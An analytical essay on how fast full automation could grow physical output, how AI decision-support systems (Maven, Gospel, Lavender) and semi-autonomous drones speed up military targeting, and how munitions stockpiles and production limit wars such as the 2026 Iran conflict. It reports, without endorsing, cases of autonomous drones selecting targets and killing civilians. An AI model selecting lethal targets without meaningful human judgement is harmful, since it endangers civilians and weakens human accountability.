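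The maximum could also be higher than these estimates, because Binder's main calculation keeps methods that firms designed around human workers. A mine without people needs no offices or truck cabs. Returning to some older methods would also help once robots made labour cheap. Binder repeated the calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the Von Neumann rate had more than halved since then, because firms had replaced workers with expensive machinery.

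When he allows for such changes, his central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Part of that increase has weak support because an AI model, Claude, estimated without measurements how much cheaper and shorter-lived each kind of equipment could be.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth at these rates. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, but 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction's share would have to rise from under 5 to nearly 20 per cent, and that of basic metals from 0.6 to almost 7 per cent.

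Binder estimated how long the change would take using a simplified model of 71 industries, in which an imaginary planner directs all investment towards growth while keeping consumption at today's level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start out so small. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, since it is already large and expensive to expand. Every other industry needs power, so Binder treats the output of the utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

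Without construction delays, electricity output first doubles in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and in 4.3 years if they keep their current hours. The next doubling takes 1.4 and 1.9 years respectively, because the economy then has more of the industries it needs. With plausible delays and savings rates, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. If the economy saves half its income and new plant takes half a year to come into use, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With a savings rate of 30 per cent and a delay of a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

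These periods start when AI can already do all the work, and they assume that no investment is misallocated. The model's robot population grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, whereas manufacturers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year.

But a government could start small. In a simpler version of the model, investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes and receives a fixed share of national income from outside. If that share is 13 per cent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in around five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about 12 years. A self-expanding sector soon grows mostly from its own output, so starting small delays it relatively little. The sector does, however, need the rest of the economy to keep selling it whatever it can't yet make.

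### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

A year before Binder's series, the research organisation Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Their analysis starts at an earlier stage of automation than Binder's, before robots can replace workers, and allows for technology improving over time.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers, as in Shulman's account. They estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and their firms three times as productive. Output would double again as office staff whose jobs AI had taken over moved into manual work. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output twelvefold, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to tenfold.

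That seems too high. The workers would still need machines, and Binder's data suggest that American plants running every hour of the week would produce only about twice as much as they do now. His figures for factories also imply that good management would add roughly 12 per cent to output, far less than a threefold gain. The best tenth of plants produce about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs, and he attributes only a third of the differences between plants to things that AI could fix.

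In the middle stage, robots take over the manual work, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing in 2022, which produced value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, or one year or less if AI ran the plants better. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories, and then for cheaper AI management, raises the estimate to about a year. They trust this second method less, and at one point describe the likely range as "a few years".

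Binder cites Davidson and Hadshar's result as agreeing with his. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods, and both works rely on American data about the value of factories and their output.

Growth then accelerates as technology improves. The cost of making most goods falls as manufacturers gain experience, and halving the cost of building robots would double their growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

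Davidson and Hadshar's last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things from the bottom up. They base its speed limit on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also extend the cost trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number they think sunlight could power. On the most favourable assumption, robots would end up doubling in under a second, which is physically absurd, so the cost trend evidently cannot hold over so long a range. They also warn that slower progress in a single kind of equipment could hold back everything else.

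### Chips and the last human tasks

The supply of advanced chips might be impossible to double every year, however fast steelworks and robot factories multiplied, because making the chips depends on ASML's lithography machines. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that the economy could start more plants at once if each took longer to build. He conceded that one of his broader industry categories might hide this bottleneck, and that computing a thousand times more expensive than he assumed "could be a strong drag".

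This reply works better for the long run than for the first few years. An economy that had settled into rapid growth would already have built enough chip plants. Today's economy would have to train AI, run it and equip millions of robots from the same limited supply of advanced chips, and more spending could not immediately create a second supplier of the lithography machines that ASML makes.

Some jobs, such as repair, may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that people whose jobs AI had taken over could do these instead. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

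The arithmetic holds only if everyone who loses a job can do the remaining ones. But an accountant cannot quickly become a maintenance technician, and skilled tradespeople are already scarce. The limit also depends on the share of tasks that still need people. If that share were one in five, the limit would be a fivefold increase, or just over two doublings.

### Economists' slow-growth models

Most economists who study AI forecast much slower growth, and the reason is usually some version of this problem with leftover tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, give the most detailed account. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. A weak link is a task that holds back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines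 became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of total costs that goes to the automated tasks, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The calculation uses a σ of 0.3, which means substitution is difficult. If AI took over half of all paid work, amounting to a third of the economy, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth.

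If 95 per cent of tasks are automated, the same formula gives a 3.6-fold increase, compared with Binder's 20-fold. The results differ because workers stay in their old jobs in the formula, whereas Binder assumes they all move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If workers did move, and were equally good at every task, Jones and Tonetti's production function would allow at least a 20-fold increase. Much of the disagreement over the tasks that remain is therefore about how fast people can change jobs.

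Jones and Tonetti also tested their model against history and found that productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87 per cent lower if American firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. Growth came from automating one task after another, with machines that improve faster than people do. Projecting that pattern forward, they expect growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, growth would explode, but not until around 2060.

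The historical estimates are less certain than their precision makes them look. Jones and Tonetti had no direct measure of which tasks machines had taken over each year, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". When they halved its estimates, the advantage of machines over people in the private business sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their data also end in 2023, before AI researchers largely stopped writing their own code.

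Their model also produces explosive growth when machines can eventually do every task, so it does not rule out Binder's result. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models and also concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. In another paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) forecasts that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the gains. Binder leaves the timing open and asks what happens afterwards.

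Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, attributes nearly all of their disagreement to when robots will be able to do ordinary manual work. The blogger expects robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger assumes that AI's rapid progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones, but the robots of 2026 are fragile and do not yet show such progress.

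The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, and those prices fall when machines make goods in vast quantities. Binder counts physical output instead. An economy could make a hundred times as many drones while its GDP rose far less, and in a war the number of drones would matter more than GDP.

### Demand, regulation and likelihood

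Explosive growth, which economists often define as a 30 per cent annual rise in world GDP, would require massive increases in consumption, according to *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Binder gives two reasons to expect enough demand. There is plenty of unmet demand, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. And during the expansion, most of the output would be machines that other factories buy.

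Private investors would still need to believe that someone would eventually buy the final product, but a government building up its armed forces could buy the output itself. The objection that demand would run short is therefore weaker for military growth than for growth in general, although voters might object if their consumption stayed at today's level while all additional output went into factories and arms.

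Regulation could also slow the build-out. Safety rules might keep robots off public roads, and local opposition can hold up a mine or power line for years. Binder thinks regulation would delay growth but probably couldn't stop it, because factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. On Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he argued that competition makes restraint unstable. Moving is harder than this suggests, because a permissive country would still need chips, machine tools and AI models from other countries, which could refuse to sell them. Strict rules in the few countries that make these things would slow growth everywhere for some time.

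Vasco Grilo, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who recommended Binder's work, raises a more basic objection. In a short post, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) writes that the analyses show that an industrial explosion could happen but "say very little about its likelihood". This is correct, and Binder partly agrees. He writes that predicting slow growth means predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

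The Von Neumann rate is also a maximum. It leaves out bad investments, trade embargoes and enemy attacks on power stations, all of which a country in an arms race would have to expect. A defence ministry could still use Binder's transition model to judge how soon a rival's output might double once machines could do all the work. It would have to look at the robots themselves to judge whether and when machines will reach that point.

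## How targeting is being automated

Targeting is closer to full automation than weapons production is. A few drones have chosen and struck targets without human involvement after launch, but no factory yet builds drones without people. Most attacks that use AI are less automated than those drone strikes, and news coverage tends to describe three different arrangements in the same words.

| | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
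|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, from candidates that the software proposes or ranks | Searches data, suggests targets and weapons |
| Last-stretch guidance | A person, usually a pilot watching the drone's video | Steers the drone into the chosen target |
| Autonomous weapon | The software, within limits that people set before launch | Finds, selects and attacks |

A drone that guides itself over the last stretch to its target can carry the same camera, computer and recognition software as an autonomous weapon. The two may differ only in a single setting, so outsiders often cannot tell which one an army is using.

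### From sensor to strike

The kill chain begins with far more images than people can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the main American targeting software by the Washington think tank CSIS.

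Developers train computer-vision models to find targets, using footage in which people have marked tanks, guns and other objects. The model draws a labelled box around anything similar in new footage, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Ukraine's Avengers model processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of Russian equipment in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. The ministry gives no rate for false alarms, which can be high even when a model seems accurate. For example, if one truck in 20 on a road is military, a model that detects 90 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones will flag more civilian trucks than military ones.

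Fixing a target means finding its exact location and confirming what it is. Software combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Old records are a particular danger at this step because a database may have the exact coordinates of a building but still list it as a barracks years after the soldiers left.

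During tracking, the software follows the object from frame to frame and from one camera to the next. It can lose a white van under trees and pick up a different white van on the other side.

A person then chooses what to attack and with which weapon. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by flying time, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Officers previously had to move the information by hand between eight or nine systems. Ukraine's defence ministry says that when people coordinated manually, 15 to 20 minutes could pass between an observer's sighting and the first shot, which gave a vehicle time to leave.

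Software can compare images from before and after a strike, and people decide whether to attack again. A burnt decoy may look like a destroyed tank. If someone adds that footage to the training data with the label "tank", the next version of the model will be more likely to mistake decoys for tanks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that such errors pass from each algorithm to the next and that people tend to accept the results without checking them. She gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. By the time a wrong label reaches a commander, it has coordinates, a track and a recommended weapon attached, so it looks as reliable as a correct one.

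### Maven, from Somalia to Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system supplied by the software company Palantir, combines the resulting detections with other intelligence. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

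American forces used Maven's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the three men inside were farm labourers driving home. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, Maven's detection was correct, because it showed only that a vehicle was there, not who was in it.

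Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. The US government keeps secret which strikes used the software, and the increase may have had other causes, such as commanders having more freedom to strike.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American officers in Germany used Maven to locate Russian forces and passed the positions to Ukrainian commanders, who decided what to attack. Ukraine was a hard test because Maven's training images emphasized deserts and its success rate fell in other terrain. In American tests from that period, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

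Its speed is much better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell that relied on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed American intelligence official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and large language models with a further fivefold increase. The language models let analysts query the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

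Maven's largest test was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

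These totals count strikes, so they don't measure how many targets Maven found. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, and a strike also needs an aircraft or a missile. CSIS calls the opening day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the assault as nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq. If both are right, the speed of targeting staff has increased much more than the size of the campaign. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a Washington Post report that Maven can now process 5,000 targets a day. That is at least ten times the number American forces were striking each day after three weeks, so by then something other than analysis was evidently limiting the strikes.

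On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. American investigators found the United States responsible, according to officials cited by the New York Times. Some commentators blamed Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. Defense One (2026) objected that this misunderstands Claude's role as only one part of a larger system. Wrong target data can come from a person or a program, and a screen that merges 179 sources may display both the same way. The Pentagon has since ordered Claude removed from the system in a dispute over limits on its use.

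### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects that may have a military use, while Lavender deals with people. Lavender became public through *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

In their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics the person shared with known militants. A high score made someone a potential target, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's suggestions. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Another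 program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a listed man returned home, often to his family, as The Conversation describes.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Confirming that a target is male would catch the mistake if a woman had been using a militant's phone, but not if a civilian man had a militant's name. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with roughly nine years at half an hour each.

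The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026). It says an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm from that particular attack.

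Both accounts could be partly true, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Written rules are weak evidence of how tired staff behaved in the first weeks of a war, and anonymous testimony cannot establish how common the 20-second check was. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims. There is less disagreement about the growth in target numbers. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris comparing the two accounts, points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

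### Drones that steer themselves and drones that choose

Pilots fly most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming can break the radio link in the last seconds of an attack. With last-stretch guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact, even if the link fails. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

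Militaries can counter jamming without making drones autonomous by controlling them through a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's fly this way. The cable keeps a person in control throughout the flight, but its weight and length limit the drone's range.

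The Polish think tank OSW (2025) notes that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible answer to the army's lack of soldiers. But every piloted drone needs a trained operator, whom the enemy is trying to kill. According to Euromaidan Press, pilots struggle to fly more than five drones at once, whereas software could potentially control hundreds.

The best public count of AI-guided attacks covers only the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of over 200 kilometres. A defence source told Rozouvan, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, or about 110 a day. Most of those strikes used the drone's AI guidance and targeting. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 40,000 Hornets a year, equal to at most about 2 per cent of the millions of short-range drones it makes annually.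 An unknown share of those short-range drones also have some AI guidance.

The Hornet shows how the categories have blurred. Its tracking system can detect, follow and attack a target by itself, so the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if nobody picks the target first. The count does not separate strikes on trucks selected by a person from strikes on trucks the drone found.

Evidence of drones clearly choosing their own targets is limited to a few cases. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly killed Russian soldiers with such drones during a test near the town of Chasiv Yar, using a setting nicknamed "Terminator mode". The report appeared only in June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

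A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* describes a small drone that its operators had programmed to fly to a particular petrol station and select an object to hit there, most likely a propane tank. It crashed into a wall instead and killed three civilians. Investigators found no antennas on such drones, so no pilot could have been steering. They also recovered an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and read its code, which listed the kinds of target it had learned to recognize.

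Russia has continued these attacks, striking Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. Others only navigate by themselves when satellite signals fail. Ukraine reportedly planned to send around 1,000 drones a night to close Moscow's airports. Each drone would compare its camera view with stored aerial pictures. Ukraine had not carried out this plan by late August, according to editor Nick Turse's introduction to Gordon's *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026).

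Price is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to autonomous weapons, but reliability still is. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already have the capability but do not use it widely. They mostly use autonomy for single tasks, such as following a vehicle or steering through the last stretch of a flight.

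### Ukraine opens its battlefield data

Recognition software depends on labelled combat footage, and Ukraine has more of it than any other country willing to share. On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that Ukrainian companies and foreign partners could use this footage to train AI models. The collection includes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026). The German broadcaster DW puts the underlying footage at more than two million hours, with five terabytes added daily.

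Ukraine's partners train their models on a ministry platform without direct access to sensitive databases, and they receive only data selected for their task. A company that builds interceptors, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shahed drones from different angles but no pictures of trenches, an expert told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). In return, Ukraine expects better autonomous systems for its own front. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see the offer as a way for Ukraine to give the allies it depends on a reason to need it too.

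The data go out of date quickly because the enemy reacts to the models. Russian crews fit cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognize them. A continuous supply of new footage is therefore more useful than a large archive. The footage is also specific to this war, so two million hours of armour and infantry in Ukrainian fields would do little to help a model tell a warship from a ferry.

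A fully automated military would still be limited by its supply of up-to-date pictures of how an enemy hides. Robots could build a million more drones, but the pictures come only from its own fighting or an ally's.

### Whether approval still means much

American, Israeli and Ukrainian officials say that people make the final decision. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Cooper said this about Iran in March 2026. Ukraine withholds grants from weapons developers who ignore its ethical rules. One reason for keeping people in charge is that the law requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and refuse an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with its military value. A model that recognizes propane tanks cannot make the last judgement, because it has learned nothing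 about the people nearby or why the tank matters.

Reported speeds leave little time for such judgements. Vision of Humanity describes an American goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people divided these evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Palantir's chief technology officer said that one person had done the targeting work for 1,000 sites in two weeks, work that took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. Working 12 hours every day without breaks, that person would have had about ten minutes per site.

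A short final check can be enough if the earlier work was thorough. If analysts have studied a radar station for a year, the officer who approves the strike needs only to confirm that nothing has changed. Ten minutes is very little time to check a man whom a program first flagged that morning. The check also has to use information from outside the program's own data, because an analyst who looks up a suspect in the same database that produced the suggestion will usually find that the two match.

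Time pressure makes people defer to machines even when a mistake could kill their own side. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. The Patriot crew would have needed both the willingness to doubt the system's classification and a second source of information to check it against.

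How often reviewers reject a system's suggestions would be a better test of human approval than how long they take. If a tenth of the suggestions are wrong and officers reject almost none, their approval adds delay without adding accuracy. Militaries have publicized their speed far more readily than their rejection rates, and sometimes they cannot reconstruct what happened. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, an official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether it had used AI.

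Armies could hire more reviewers, strike less, or let each approval cover more. Reviewers are scarce, and few commanders at war want to strike less. Slowing down may also make military sense. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and nearly nine months into the war Iran was still attacking American forces.

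Broader approvals are still the easiest way to use a larger arsenal. The Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a petrol station and let the drone select which object to hit there. Similarly, an officer could approve attacks in the morning on any military vehicle on a certain road until nightfall, but would have to judge the risk to civilians then, without knowing that a bus would break down beside a convoy at noon.

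## How production turns into advantage in war

A military that finds targets faster also uses up its weapons faster. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. When the Iran war began in February 2026, the United States had about 3,100 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are launched from ships and submarines, according to a CSIS estimate in TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report*. It also had about 4,400 JASSMs, which are launched from aircraft, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Firing one missile at each target Maven can process would have used up both stocks in a day and a half. After that, the rate of missile strikes would have depended on how fast factories could make more.

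### How long a stock of weapons lasts

A stock of weapons lasts for this many days:

stock ÷ (daily use − daily production)

If production keeps up with use, a military can keep firing indefinitely. In the Iran war, American production of Patriot interceptors fell far short of use. The Patriot, which costs $3.9 million, is one of the few American weapons that can stop a ballistic missile. The United States had 2,330 of the current types and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, or 27 to 37 a day, according to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that American forces received only 172 in all of fiscal 2026, or about one every two days. At those rates of firing and delivery, the prewar stock would have lasted 64 to 87 days. To keep firing at that pace indefinitely, the United States would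 have needed 10,000 to 13,000 new interceptors a year.

Its allies were firing them too. The coalition as a whole used at least 1,700 in five weeks, equal to nearly three years of production, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026).

The stock lasted longer than the formula suggests because Iran fired less as the war went on. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but that after a week drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent. By late July, when the ceasefire had collapsed, between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors remained, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Pentagon keeps the true numbers secret, but an American official told ABC News that CSIS's figures were roughly in line with estimated use (*US stockpile of Patriot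 interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

The coalition's own firing also slowed. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours*, count 5,197 munitions in the first four days. Their later RUSI commentary, *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, counts 11,294 in 16 days. Daily use fell from about 1,300 in the first four days to about 510 in the next 12, although the targeting software had not slowed.

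Faster targeting raises the number of weapons a military could use in a day, but the number it actually uses also depends on what the enemy is firing and how many targets are worth hitting. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* argues that governments will want bigger stockpiles once software can fill a target list within hours. But it concedes that there is no evidence that the software caused the extra demand for missiles in this war.

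### Why replacement takes years

American forces fired roughly as many JASSMs as Tomahawks, but the two stocks will recover at very different speeds. The recovery dates and purchase rates below come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis of the Pentagon's budget documents.

| | Used in the first 39 days | Average US purchases per year, past decade | Back to prewar level |
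|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | 86 | late 2030 |
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 225 | mid-2029 or later |
| JASSM | about 1,100 | nearly 500 | within about a year |

A JASSM or a Tomahawk ordered today takes about four years to arrive. The JASSM stock will recover sooner because the Air Force has bought the missile in bulk for years, so the production line is already running at full speed and missiles from earlier orders are still arriving. The factories' production rate before the war was therefore what mattered in 2026.

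CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reports that the Navy requested 785 Tomahawks for fiscal 2027, and that the Army's share brings the total to 1,049, compared with 57 the year before. Congress first has to provide the money, and officials then take several months to sign a contract. The first Tomahawk arrives 34 months after the contract is signed, in March 2030 on Park's reading of the Pentagon's schedule, and the rest of the order follows over most of a year. More money does little to shorten this wait. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts on nine munitions, including the Tomahawk and the Patriot, but Park concludes that the problem is now time rather than money.

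The delay goes back to the end of the Cold War, when the Pentagon told defence companies to merge or find other business. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that the remaining companies organized for efficient production at peacetime rates, because everyone regarded spare capacity as waste.

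Full automation would shorten some of these steps. The Pentagon's standard production rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week, which leaves the tools idle for 128 of 168 hours a week. According to Park, the existing Patriot tooling could make 2,000 missiles a year instead of about 650 if the plant ran several shifts. Lockheed Martin has to hire people and find more parts to do that, and does not expect to reach the higher rate until 2030. Robots that worked through the night would immediately solve the hiring problem.

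Automated assembly lines would still depend on scarce parts and materials, and would stop if they ran out of explosive, just as human ones do. Solid rocket motors also need time to cure. According to analysis published by RUSI, the United States has a single factory for military high explosives, the Holston plant in Tennessee, which supplies cheap gun ammunition as well as missiles. China mines or refines most of the world's tungsten, gallium and germanium and restricts their export.

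### Battle results and the next design

A drone factory's output matters only if the drones still work when they reach the front. In Ukraine, both sides constantly change their jammers, radios and tactics. According to Urbanski's RUSI commentary, Ukrainian companies have cut their drone design cycle to weeks. Ukraine goes through dozens of these cycles in less time than it takes to build a Tomahawk missile.

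This feedback can restore lost effectiveness faster than extra production can make up for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a country's drones hit something until an enemy jammer cuts the share to a tenth. The country now needs five times as many drones for the same number of hits. An economy that doubled every year would take 2.3 years to raise output that much, while a better radio might restore the old hit rate in three weeks.

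Mass production also makes slow redesign more wasteful. If the enemy learns to jam a drone, and the plant making 1,000 of them a day needs three weeks to change the design, it will make 21,000 more drones that can be jammed. If the change takes six months, it will make about 180,000. An automated military would therefore want factories that can switch designs as easily as software is updated. Machina's robot cells are a step toward this, but a drone that needs a new chip still can't be built until a chip plant makes the chip.

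A smaller country with good engineers and fresh combat data can make up for a large gap in output, at least for a while, by redesigning its weapons quickly. This advantage would shrink if the larger country's AI could redesign weapons just as quickly, and the argument for automation gives no reason to think it couldn't. The AI would still need battle reports to learn from.

### The cost-exchange ratio

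The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses in answering. During the Iran war, American aircraft shot down some Iranian Shahed drones with AIM-120 air-to-air missiles, which cost $1.03 million each. CSIS prices LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, at $35,000, and if the original costs about the same, the ratio is

$35,000 : $1,030,000 ≈ 1 : 29

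A pilot who fires two missiles to be sure of a hit doubles the gap. A higher drone price narrows it. The ratio is 1 to 19 if LUCAS costs $55,000, the figure in CSIS's later article on the munitions industry.

The United States could afford such an exchange for some time, but a rich defender is likely to run out of missiles long before it runs out of money. Shooting down 2,000 drones this way, as many as Iran fired in four days, would cost about $2.1 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the Senate committee's defence bill for one year. But it would take 2,000 missiles, and the manufacturer, RTX, plans to build just over 1,900 a year after its current expansion.

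The ratio also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. American forces have received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, the long-range system used alongside the Patriot, so a million dollars is a low price for a missile that saves one.

Defenders can reverse the cost ratio between attack and defense with the right weapon. CSIS reports that the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones at under $10,000 each to fight Shaheds. With these drones, the attacker spends at least three times as much as the defender. Guns are cheaper still. In the first 16 days, coalition guns fired about 509,500 rounds costing around $25 million, while missile interceptors cost at least $19 billion.

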